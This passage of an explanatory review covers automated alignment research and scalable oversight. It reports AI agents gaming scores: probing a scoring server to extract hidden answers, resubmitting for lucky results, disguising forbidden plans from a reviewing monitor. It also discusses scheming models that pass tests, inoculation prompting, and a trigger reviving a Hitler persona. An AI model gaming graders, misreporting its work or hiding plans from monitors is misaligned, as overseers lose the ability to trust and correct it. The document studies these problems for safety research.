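Each agent had its own workspace, and the agents shared findings and code through a forum and a common store. They could send predictions to a remote server as often as they liked and receive a PGR in return, but had no access to the correct answers. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internals. Without different starting points, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas. They also did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because they then rushed into full experiments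 instead of trying an idea in a small test first.

Many of the successful methods came from directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates the teacher's error rate on different kinds of example and combines this with the student's own predictions to produce better labels. Another, at 0.75, keeps only the half of the examples whose teacher labels best fit how the student already groups similar texts. The researchers could still understand the methods, and doing so took far less time than inventing them would have.

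### Hacks that nobody predicted

The agents also gamed the score in ways that Wen and colleagues had not foreseen:

- On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. It told the student to pick that answer and ignored the teacher.
- On programming problems, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. Others simply ran the code against tests of their own.
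- Some agents trained the same method many times from different random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model.
- Some extracted correct answers from the server. They changed one prediction, left the rest alone and checked whether the score rose or fell.

The last trick could in principle reveal every answer to a 1,000-question test in 1,001 submissions. The agents used it only on the five questions they were least sure about. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in several hundred hours of work. When the researchers closed one loophole, the agents found others.

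These hacks show that an objective score helps little if it can rise for the wrong reasons. The agents weren't necessarily reward seekers, since the hacks may have been habits. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the trial, reports that the researchers detected the hacks and disqualified the entries.

The 0.97 result remains in some doubt even after disqualification. The agents could check their scores on the test questions as often as they liked, so even an honest agent was choosing methods that happened to suit those questions. The comparison with people was also loose, because the two researchers were tuning published methods while the agents were free to invent their own.

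In a better test, Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and programming, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still double the human-tuned methods' programming score. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

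The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the best method would have worked at that scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the problem was their simple way of asking the model for its opinion, but they did not test a more elaborate one.

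The paper's most important warning is that ordinary held-out tests can fail to expose methods that exploit quirks of the data. On mathematics and programming, such methods also did well on test questions from harder or different sources, because those questions had the same quirks. For instance, the most common answer to a competition problem may be right just as often as the most common answer to an easier one. A high score on new questions therefore did not show that a method used the teacher at all. Someone had to read the method to recognise that it was irrelevant to the research question.

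### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a follow-up study that replaced a stand-in problem with faults in real models. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth), privacy violations and reward hacking.

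Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, chose a method, described it in a short paper and trained the target model for about half an hour. The researchers froze the paper before the agent knew the result, so the agent couldn't invent a justification afterwards. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied behaviour from a stronger model.

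For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark. They then took the geometric mean of these results, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero. This discourages agents from specialising in the easiest benchmark.

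Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The researchers then tested the methods in ways the agents had not been able to optimise for. On all ten failures, the top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons using Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke another and a judge rates the response.

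These checks are much stronger than those in the April trial, but some of the hidden benchmarks were more independent than others. The table gives four examples from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the report.

| Failure | What the agents optimised | What the hidden benchmark tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Answers, feedback and personal advice | Repeated pressure from a user, in a new dataset |
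| Prompt injection (obeying instructions planted in data) | Planted instructions in text | Planted instructions met while using tools |
| Power seeking | Text-adventure games and a second benchmark | Other games from the same collection |
| Privacy violation | Three privacy benchmarks | Cases under EU data law, from one of the same benchmarks |

A gain on the first two is better evidence of a general change than a gain on the last two. Petri shares no scenarios with any of the benchmarks, but its auditor, its judge and the agents that designed the methods were all Claude models. If Claude models share a blind spot about deception, for example, the audits might miss it. The diversity of the benchmarks clearly mattered, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised only one.

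### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 technical AI safety researchers to propose methods. Each had worked in the field for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, and Chen's team then carried out their proposals. On all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour paid to each researcher.

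On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the agents' advantage, because it compares their best methods with typical human ones. Anthropic also says the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

The agents also had the large advantage of being able to try again. Each run produced about 150 methods, and the best of 150 noisy scores will somewhat overstate how good the method is. The people had one attempt and never learned how it had scored. Because the score is a geometric mean, a promising idea gets zero if it makes one benchmark slightly worse, even though a small adjustment might fix the problem. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. Chen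 and colleagues therefore see the comparison as a case for letting agents search widely and having people refine what the agents find, rather than as a direct contest.

In a separate, fairer comparison, the researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents don't seem to need expert advice about where to begin on this kind of problem.

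In a further test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the score Sonnet 5 optimised and the score used in this comparison both came from Petri, so the result lacks the main trial's separate checks. The comparison also covers only the ten failures, whereas the released model's training had many other purposes.

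### Cheating and permitted costs

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. None of these attempts was among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best.

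The low rate is encouraging, but the monitor could read the agents' reasoning, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The 2.4 per cent figure also includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues warn that a more reward-seeking researcher might tamper with the scoring or select its results more carefully.

Even without cheating, a method could damage the model's general abilities and still pass the researchers' checks. They rejected any method that clearly damaged these abilities, which they measured with tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. But the instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so a drop of up to about 11 points could go undetected. Chen and colleagues report that scores on this test fell for all ten of the best methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

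Each of these drops was small enough to be chance, but all ten together probably were not. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results are not fully independent, because several failures share a target model, but the pattern still suggests a real decline. A pass-or-fail check would encourage this decline, because once an agent's method passes, the agent gains nothing by preserving any more of the ability to follow instructions. A method that gives up some of that ability for a better safety score will therefore rank highest.

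### Choosing what to measure

On an optimistic reading, these trials show that AI can already do alignment research wherever people can score it, and that people can score a lot of it. Jan Leike, who worked on the April trial, had made this case earlier in the year in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that researchers can measure progress on several supervision problems using PGR, on the alignment of released models using automated audits, and on methods of containing untrustworthy models using simulated attacks. He thinks that in other areas researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise for it, and revise it until it was hard to game.

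Leike admits his team made little progress in 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks. He doubts this will block the plan, because researchers spend only a small part of their time on judgements of taste, and people can still read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does. The April trial supports his second point, since the researchers understood the agents' methods and recognised the hacks once they saw them.

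Wen and colleagues write that the bottleneck is shifting from having and testing ideas to "designing evals", meaning finding scores that agents can improve without gaming them. A month before the trial, Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that the scarce skill is turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. He thought AI could suggest ways to make a worry precise, but people would still have to judge whether a suggestion captured the right worry. He thought this was unlikely to change within eighteen months.

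The two readings agree about what happened but differ over how much of alignment research remains once agents can do the scorable part. The time that people now spend on judgement is a poor guide to how much remains. Deciding that PGR was a good stand-in for supervising superhuman models may have taken an afternoon, but the value of 800 hours of work depends on that decision. A reader of Leike's essay adds that such judgements aren't separate steps that someone could audit. An agent makes dozens of them whenever it writes code, chooses what to plot or decides which result looks interesting, and closely related models may all make the same mistake.

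The trials can't settle this disagreement because in both, people chose the problems, picked the benchmarks, decided which tricks counted as cheating and noticed when a high score was meaningless. A reward seeker could have done the agents' share of the work about as well as a model with better motives, at least where the hidden checks were sound. The trials give no comparable evidence about a reward seeker that has to design the checks itself. Its reward would then depend on whether reviewers liked its benchmark, and a benchmark can look rigorous but miss the failure that matters.

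Chen and colleagues suggest scoring part of this judgement by training a model to predict which new faults the next generation of AI models will have. The model would use only information from before that generation existed, and its score would depend on how well its predictions matched the faults people later found. This would reward foresight about what to measure, but not a correct warning about a fault that nobody noticed. A reward seeker would therefore learn to predict the faults that people discover.

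## Models that pursue the intended goal where graders cannot check

An intended-goal model would also look for faults that would otherwise go undiscovered, because its goal is to make the next model safe, whether or not it gets credit. If asked to forecast a town's water demand, it would investigate whether the largest employer is likely to leave, even if the grader would never notice if it left that out. Developers would still have to grade its work during training, but the quality of the work would no longer be limited by what they could check.

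The motive doesn't have to be pure, since a fairly modest concern for quality was enough in the ten-hour example. But Redwood Research points out that a model may do badly on hard-to-check tasks even when it is trying, because it has had little useful feedback on them. A model pursuing the intended goal might therefore overlook the employer too, though it would have no reason to hide its doubts in a polished report.

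### Two reporters with the same training score

To produce such a model, developers have to teach the intended goal through examples they can check, but other goals fit those examples equally well. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary security system called the SmartVault.

An AI operates a vault's many sensors and motors to protect a diamond. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

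The AI must have taken the tampering into account somewhere to predict the video. The developers therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on simple scenes in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly about scenes that nobody can follow.

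This training could produce either of two reporters. The direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms, so it answers with what people should believe. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

| What happens | Can people check? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
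|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a false picture | No | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, where developers have no reliable answers to train on. If people label the simple scenes perfectly, both reporters get a perfect score, and the data doesn't determine which one training will produce. If people make any mistakes, the human simulator scores higher. Suppose they label 1,000 scenes and get ten wrong. A perfect simulator repeats those ten mistakes and so matches every label, while the direct translator matches only 990.

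This shows only that the training could fail. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They also give a reason to hope the training might work, which is that the predictor has to understand the scene anyway, so translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but they don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI can find ways round them.

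One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. But if they rewarded any difference in the answers, a reporter could earn the reward by responding to something irrelevant, such as the temperature in the vault.

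The human simulator isn't necessarily a reward seeker, since it may predict people's beliefs without pursuing any goal. But a reward seeker would give the same answers, because a grader who believes the diamond is safe will mark "no" as wrong. An intended-goal model has to do more than an honest reporter, since it must choose good actions as well as describe them truthfully. The SmartVault is therefore a simplified version of the problem, and even in this version, checked examples alone may not be enough to train an honest reporter.

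### Students that outdo their teachers

Experiments can partly answer whether models copy their supervisors' mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had small models label examples, then trained much stronger models on those labels. They introduced the PGR score that Anthropic's nine Claude agents later worked to raise. A score of 1 means that the stronger model does as well as it would if trained on correct labels.

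The OpenAI researchers used models from the GPT-4 family to do 22 language tasks, solve chess puzzles, and predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

| Task and method | Typical PGR |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, ordinary training | About 0.5 for the largest students |
| Language tasks, with a bonus for confidence | Nearly 0.8 |
| Chess puzzles, ordinary training | From near 0 with the smallest teachers to above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
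| Preferred replies, ordinary training | About 0.1 |

The confidence bonus rewards a student for making confident predictions, even when they disagree with the label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. No method worked on every task, and results were particularly poor on the task closest to ordinary alignment training, in which developers use predictions of human preference as the reward.

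The students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell as the student learned the teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 0.05 on that task and 0.15 on the language tasks, but the researchers could identify that moment only by using the correct answers. With unlimited data, ordinary training should in theory produce a perfect copy of the teacher.

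However, larger students agreed less with their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. This suggests that a capable model may find the truth easier to learn than someone else's mistakes. But Burns and colleagues warn that the errors of a small language model may be unusually hard to imitate. Future models will probably have a detailed understanding of what people believe, which would make human errors much easier to copy. The students had also already been trained on human writing that included good answers to similar questions. A model doing work beyond human ability would not have had such examples.

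### From easy questions to hard ones

Developers can also avoid bad labels by training only on questions that people can answer reliably. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data this keeps:

(accuracy after easy training − accuracy without training) / (accuracy after hard training − accuracy without training).

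All three accuracies are for hard questions. If a model gets 50 per cent right without training, 60 per cent after training on hard examples and 58 per cent after training on easy ones, the result is 0.8, even though the model still gets 42 per cent of the hard questions wrong.

The result was usually between 0.7 and 1 on school science, university-level science, arithmetic problems and general knowledge. Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge a model already has, even for hard questions. Easy examples can be the better choice when hard ones are expensive or often mislabelled. The benefit may begin to shrink when the difficulty gap between the easy examples and the hard questions is large enough.

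Later results are more mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question in six benchmarks is for a model. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Improvement carried over best to neighbouring levels. It shrank over wider gaps, where some models did worse than before training.

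The different measures of difficulty may explain part of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these are mostly poor predictors of what is hard for models. Examples that are easy for people may therefore include many that are hard for a model, which would make the jump from easy to hard examples smaller than it looks. For scalable oversight, the human measure matters more, because developers need to know whether training carries over from work people can check to work they can't.

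The training method matters too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the larger problems, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. Performance still fell as the problems grew.

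### Why knowing the answer is not the same as wanting to give it

These studies all score models on questions with known answers, so they measure whether ability carries over but reveal much less about motives. On a hard exam with a correct answer key, a reward seeker that expects accurate marking tries to give the same true answers as an intended-goal model. To tell the two apart, developers need a question where the model knows the true answer and knows that the grader believes a false one.

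Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave models pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and wrote into the prompt that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. They then tested methods for getting models to pick the right solution without correct labels for these problems. Some methods used no correct labels at all, and others used labels only from a much easier task.

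Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the character's opinion was present. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The methods apparently picked up whichever feature was most prominent in the model, and someone's agreement was more prominent than extra punctuation. When the researchers asked for the factual accuracy of political statements, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than the facts.

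In one striking success, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to rank computer commands by whether they were malicious. The probe ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87 per cent of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67 per cent of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

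No method was reliable across all the tests. Their confidence was about as high on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on arithmetic. Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 models that answered without reasoning first and tested no method that retrains the whole model, so newer systems might do better. Their warning about silent failure would still apply, because developers would not see accuracy fall on a task that nobody can check.

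*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows a simpler obstacle, which is that a model may be unable to guess what people want. Its method looks for a set of labels that a model finds consistent and can predict from one another. On some ordinary tasks, this works about as well as training on correct labels. The researchers then invented a person who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and asked a model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. Models presumably have some idea of honest and careful research, so that goal is a better starting point than the sun preference. But developers may also have preferences that are just as hard to guess, such as how much evidence they need before they call a system safe.

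### Giving permission to cheat

A model that has the intended goal may still lose it if later training uses flawed rewards. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by telling the model during training that a shortcut is allowed. Suppose the grader rewards citations without opening them. Developers add a line to the training prompts allowing the model to pad its reference list. A model that pads is then following instructions, so the reward strengthens obedience instead of deceit. Once developers remove the line, the model should stop padding.

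MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested inoculation in a November 2025 study that other researchers later tried to reproduce with open models. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting substantially reduced the wider misbehaviour that had come with reward hacking. Redwood Research notes that the inoculated models were still somewhat misaligned and still hacked their rewards after training.

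Inoculation thus seems to do more to keep cheating from leading to other bad behavior than to stop the cheating itself. That is valuable for safety but less helpful for hard-to-check work, where a padded reference list misleads readers even if the model behaves well otherwise.

Redwood Research suggests several reasons why the cheating might survive. The permission may be too vague to cover what the model does. This is a particular problem on hard-to-check tasks, because developers can't name a flaw they haven't noticed. The model may also learn to ignore the permission. If every training prompt allows cheating, a model that always cheats scores just as well as one that checks for permission first, and it needs less computation.

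Dubiński and colleagues looked for misbehaviour that inoculation might leave hidden. In one experiment they trained GPT-4.1 on ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, all in the same unusual format. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers in that format. They then repeated the training with the inoculating instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, this suppressed the effect when they tested the model with no instruction.

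With the training instruction restored, the models answered "Hitler" nearly every time. Related instructions also brought the persona back at substantial rates, even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the training instruction. Results varied widely, and under a prompt to be funny when roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler while others did so in 90 per cent of answers. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only under instructions very close to the original.

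If a prohibition can trigger the behaviour it forbids, developers cannot assume that telling an inoculated model not to cheat will help. Redwood Research believes Anthropic probably used inoculation on Opus 4.6, which cheated more often on impossible interface tasks when told not to. The prohibition might have triggered the extra cheating, though the difference could also be due to chance.

These experiments differ from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. So Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself under an inoculation prompt. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. Prompts that were merely similar or opposite in meaning produced no misalignment in the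 model trained on its own answers. This is reassuring because developers can avoid using the exact training prompt after release. In a further test, however, training on a model's own answers helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

Adding ordinary good examples to the training data can also hide a problem. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful conversation, it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent when they asked for answers in a format that resembled code. A tester who used only the standard questions would have concluded that a little good data had fixed the model.

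### Shaping the goal before the reward arrives

Developers can also try to establish good motives before reinforcement learning begins. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, proposes training a model on documents that describe the character developers want. Developers would then use reinforcement learning to reward the traits that are easiest to check, hoping that the model acquires the others too.

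The essay bases this on an earlier experiment with an undesirable character. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about AI systems that flatter reward models, which listed many behaviours of such systems. The researchers then rewarded only some of these behaviours, and the model showed the others too. If good traits are linked in the same way, rewarding honest test reports might also strengthen honesty about research that nobody can check. The researchers could confirm the link in their experiment only because they could observe the behaviours they had not rewarded.

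*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that when training data is scarce, or when rewards are noisy or only a stand-in for the truth, whether reinforcement learning succeeds depends largely on what the model learned beforehand. Models whose reward levelled off quickly often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, and what they learned did not generalise. Training them on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning restored their ability to generalise, while more reinforcement learning was unlikely to help. This supports putting effort into training before reinforcement learning, but it is evidence about ability rather than motive, since a reward seeker can also reason soundly.

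Good motives may also fade. Redwood Research expects documents about character to have less effect as developers do more reinforcement learning, because training can remove any trait that lowers reward. For example, if a model learns from the documents to report faulty tests, but the grader takes off a point for each report, enough training will probably stop the model from reporting them.

Mallen therefore suggests adding a small amount of reinforcement learning with no permission to cheat, using the tasks and graders that developers trust most. The model would then have earned some reward for honest work under ordinary instructions, so developers would not rely entirely on the hope that it behaves well once they remove the inoculation prompt.

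If this worked, it would be hard to tell why, because high-quality reward should also redirect a model that only pursues a high score. The model's work could improve because training had strengthened the intended goal, or because a reward seeker had changed its tactics. The difference would hardly matter on tasks similar to the trusted ones, but on work that nobody can grade, only a model pursuing the intended goal would keep up the quality.

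### Predicting what nobody can measure

Suppose developers want a model that can design experiments to reveal whether another model is honest. They can't reliably grade such designs, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to explain the main difficulty with relying on generalisation. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model will learn to predict the results of flawed tests, even though the two tasks look closely related. Developers also can't check how well the training carried over, because they would have to grade the experimental designs.

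They would therefore have to predict how the model will generalise instead of measuring it. Bowkis and colleagues think that either a detailed theory of generalisation, backed by experiments, or a better way of evaluating the hard task itself could justify such a prediction.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that models' skill at writing is poor evidence about tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong. Writing has no clear criteria, but it is still easy to supervise because people can usually recognise good prose. Models probably write well because they have had direct feedback on similar writing. Their skill therefore gives little support to the more optimistic view that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will eventually produce good work everywhere.

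Carlsmith describes a related problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can't safely test whether a powerful model would seize control, because a failed test could be disastrous. Testing a model on hard-to-check research may be safe, but nobody can judge the result.

Carlsmith doesn't think the leap is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had an easy opportunity to do so. Developers can also study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can study a friend. They can test it in huge numbers of situations, change one detail at a time, and see how each change in training affects its behaviour. A model only has to behave well in the situations it will meet, not in every conceivable one.

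This reply is strongest where people can recognise bad behaviour. If a model refuses to steal in a thousand tests, that is good evidence about theft, but research plans that convinced reviewers are much weaker evidence, however many there are, because a reward seeker would also have produced convincing plans. Carlsmith himself lists inaccurate evaluation among the problems that make the leap harder, along with the risk that a model is deliberately misleading its testers.

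Researchers can partly get around this by using tasks that only some people find hard to judge. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts supervise a model on work that experts can grade afterwards, or using research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. Researchers could then predict how well different kinds of training will carry over and check their predictions. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* makes a similar case for studying models with known, deliberately created faults. A method that repeatedly predicted such results would deserve some trust on harder tasks, though researchers would still have to assume that the same patterns hold for work no expert can judge.

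The essay also explains why success so far is only limited evidence. Its author considers most current models fairly well aligned, a more favourable view than Greenblatt's. The author thinks developers have been able to correct bad motives because the models revealed them, for example by writing misaligned plans in their reasoning or misbehaving obviously in invented scenarios. More capable models may be better at recognising tests and hiding their motives.

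### Schemers pass the same tests

A schemer trying to avoid detection may do careful work even when it seems to be unmonitored, in case the situation is a test. A reward seeker is easier to expose because it will take a sufficiently attractive shortcut if it expects the shortcut to go undetected.

Tests that catch reward seekers can therefore leave developers with a larger share of schemers. Suppose that 60 per cent of the models a training process might produce are reward seekers, 30 per cent are intended-goal models and 10 per cent are schemers. A test exposes nine in ten of the reward seekers and none of the others. Among the models that pass, about 65 per cent have the intended goal, 13 per cent are reward seekers and 22 per cent are schemers. The test has more than doubled both the chance of getting an intended-goal model and the chance of getting a schemer.

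Redwood Research adds that the methods for protecting the intended goal might make schemers more likely. These methods try to let a model learn every skill that training teaches, including how to exploit a grader, without changing its goal. If the model has a goal other than the intended one, the methods would protect that goal from correction, and the model could use its full abilities to pursue it.

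Inoculation prompting may also teach the strategy by example. Developers give the model permission to cheat so that being rewarded for cheating won't make it less willing to follow instructions. A schemer acts very similarly when it does what graders reward so that training won't change its goals. A model that understands why it was given permission has seen how to earn reward while keeping its goals intact.

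Mallen presents this as a possibility and still regards inoculation as promising, especially when combined with better graders. Researchers could test for the effect by training the same model with and without inoculation and comparing the two versions in situations where a high score now would mean less influence later. A schemer should accept a lower score, but only if it believes that the loss of influence is real and that nobody is testing it.

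## Improving the grader and the signal

If a reward seeker's work is only as good as its grading, developers can improve the work by improving the grading, without changing the model's motive. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that help weaker judges evaluate the work of stronger models. One of the simplest is to show the judge a second model's criticism of the work.

### A critic for the judge

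Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on programming problems and grid puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In a second version, the judge also heard from a critic, another copy of the strong model that could agree or disagree with the answer. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which is high only if a judge reliably recognises both right and wrong answers, so a judge that approved everything would score badly even if most answers were right.

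| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three pairings with large gains, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Reducing wrong approvals is more valuable for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a bad answer trains the model to repeat the flaw, while rejecting a good one only withholds a reward.

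Elasky and colleagues think a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of trusting them. In the two pairings without a clear gain, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges did much less checking themselves once they had a critique. This explanation is still a hypothesis because there were only five pairings. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

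Both conditions are harder to meet when a task is hard to check. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can work through that input. A critic of the water forecast can point out that the town's largest employer may leave, but the judge can't quickly find out how likely that is. The criticism would still help, because a forecaster that expects it has a reason to look into the employer's plans.

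### Debates in front of people

In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against an opponent looking for flaws. Experiments with human judges have given mixed results.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report one of the more encouraging results in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false claim about a little-known technology, then showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single model argued for one of the claims, accuracy did not improve. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief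 about the topic. Even after the debate, the judges did only somewhat better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

AI judges gained less from debate. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, though the drop could be due to chance. An earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found better results for AI judges. Debate improved human accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, and models imitating particular kinds of people judged the debates more accurately than people did, at 78.5 per cent against 70.1.

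In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall advantage for simple oversight methods when evaluators knew that a model was right most of the time. In one of their two studies, showing evaluators arguments for both answers helped, but only when the model was wrong. They also reanalysed data from a more optimistic study and concluded that its human evaluators had probably done well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

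A debater may also win by exploiting the judge. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, showed 369 people debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, they rewrote one side's arguments, adding needless jargon, logical fallacies or extra length, or making an early claim dominate. This moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the figure measures the effect of deliberate rhetoric, not how much an ordinary debate misleads. Deliberate rhetoric is still the relevant case for a reward seeker, which would use any trick it expected to work.

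Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. In the study by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote among several people raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026) gives a likely reason. Its best panel of three small language models was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the best single judge, at 89.55 per cent, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

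### Training against an opponent

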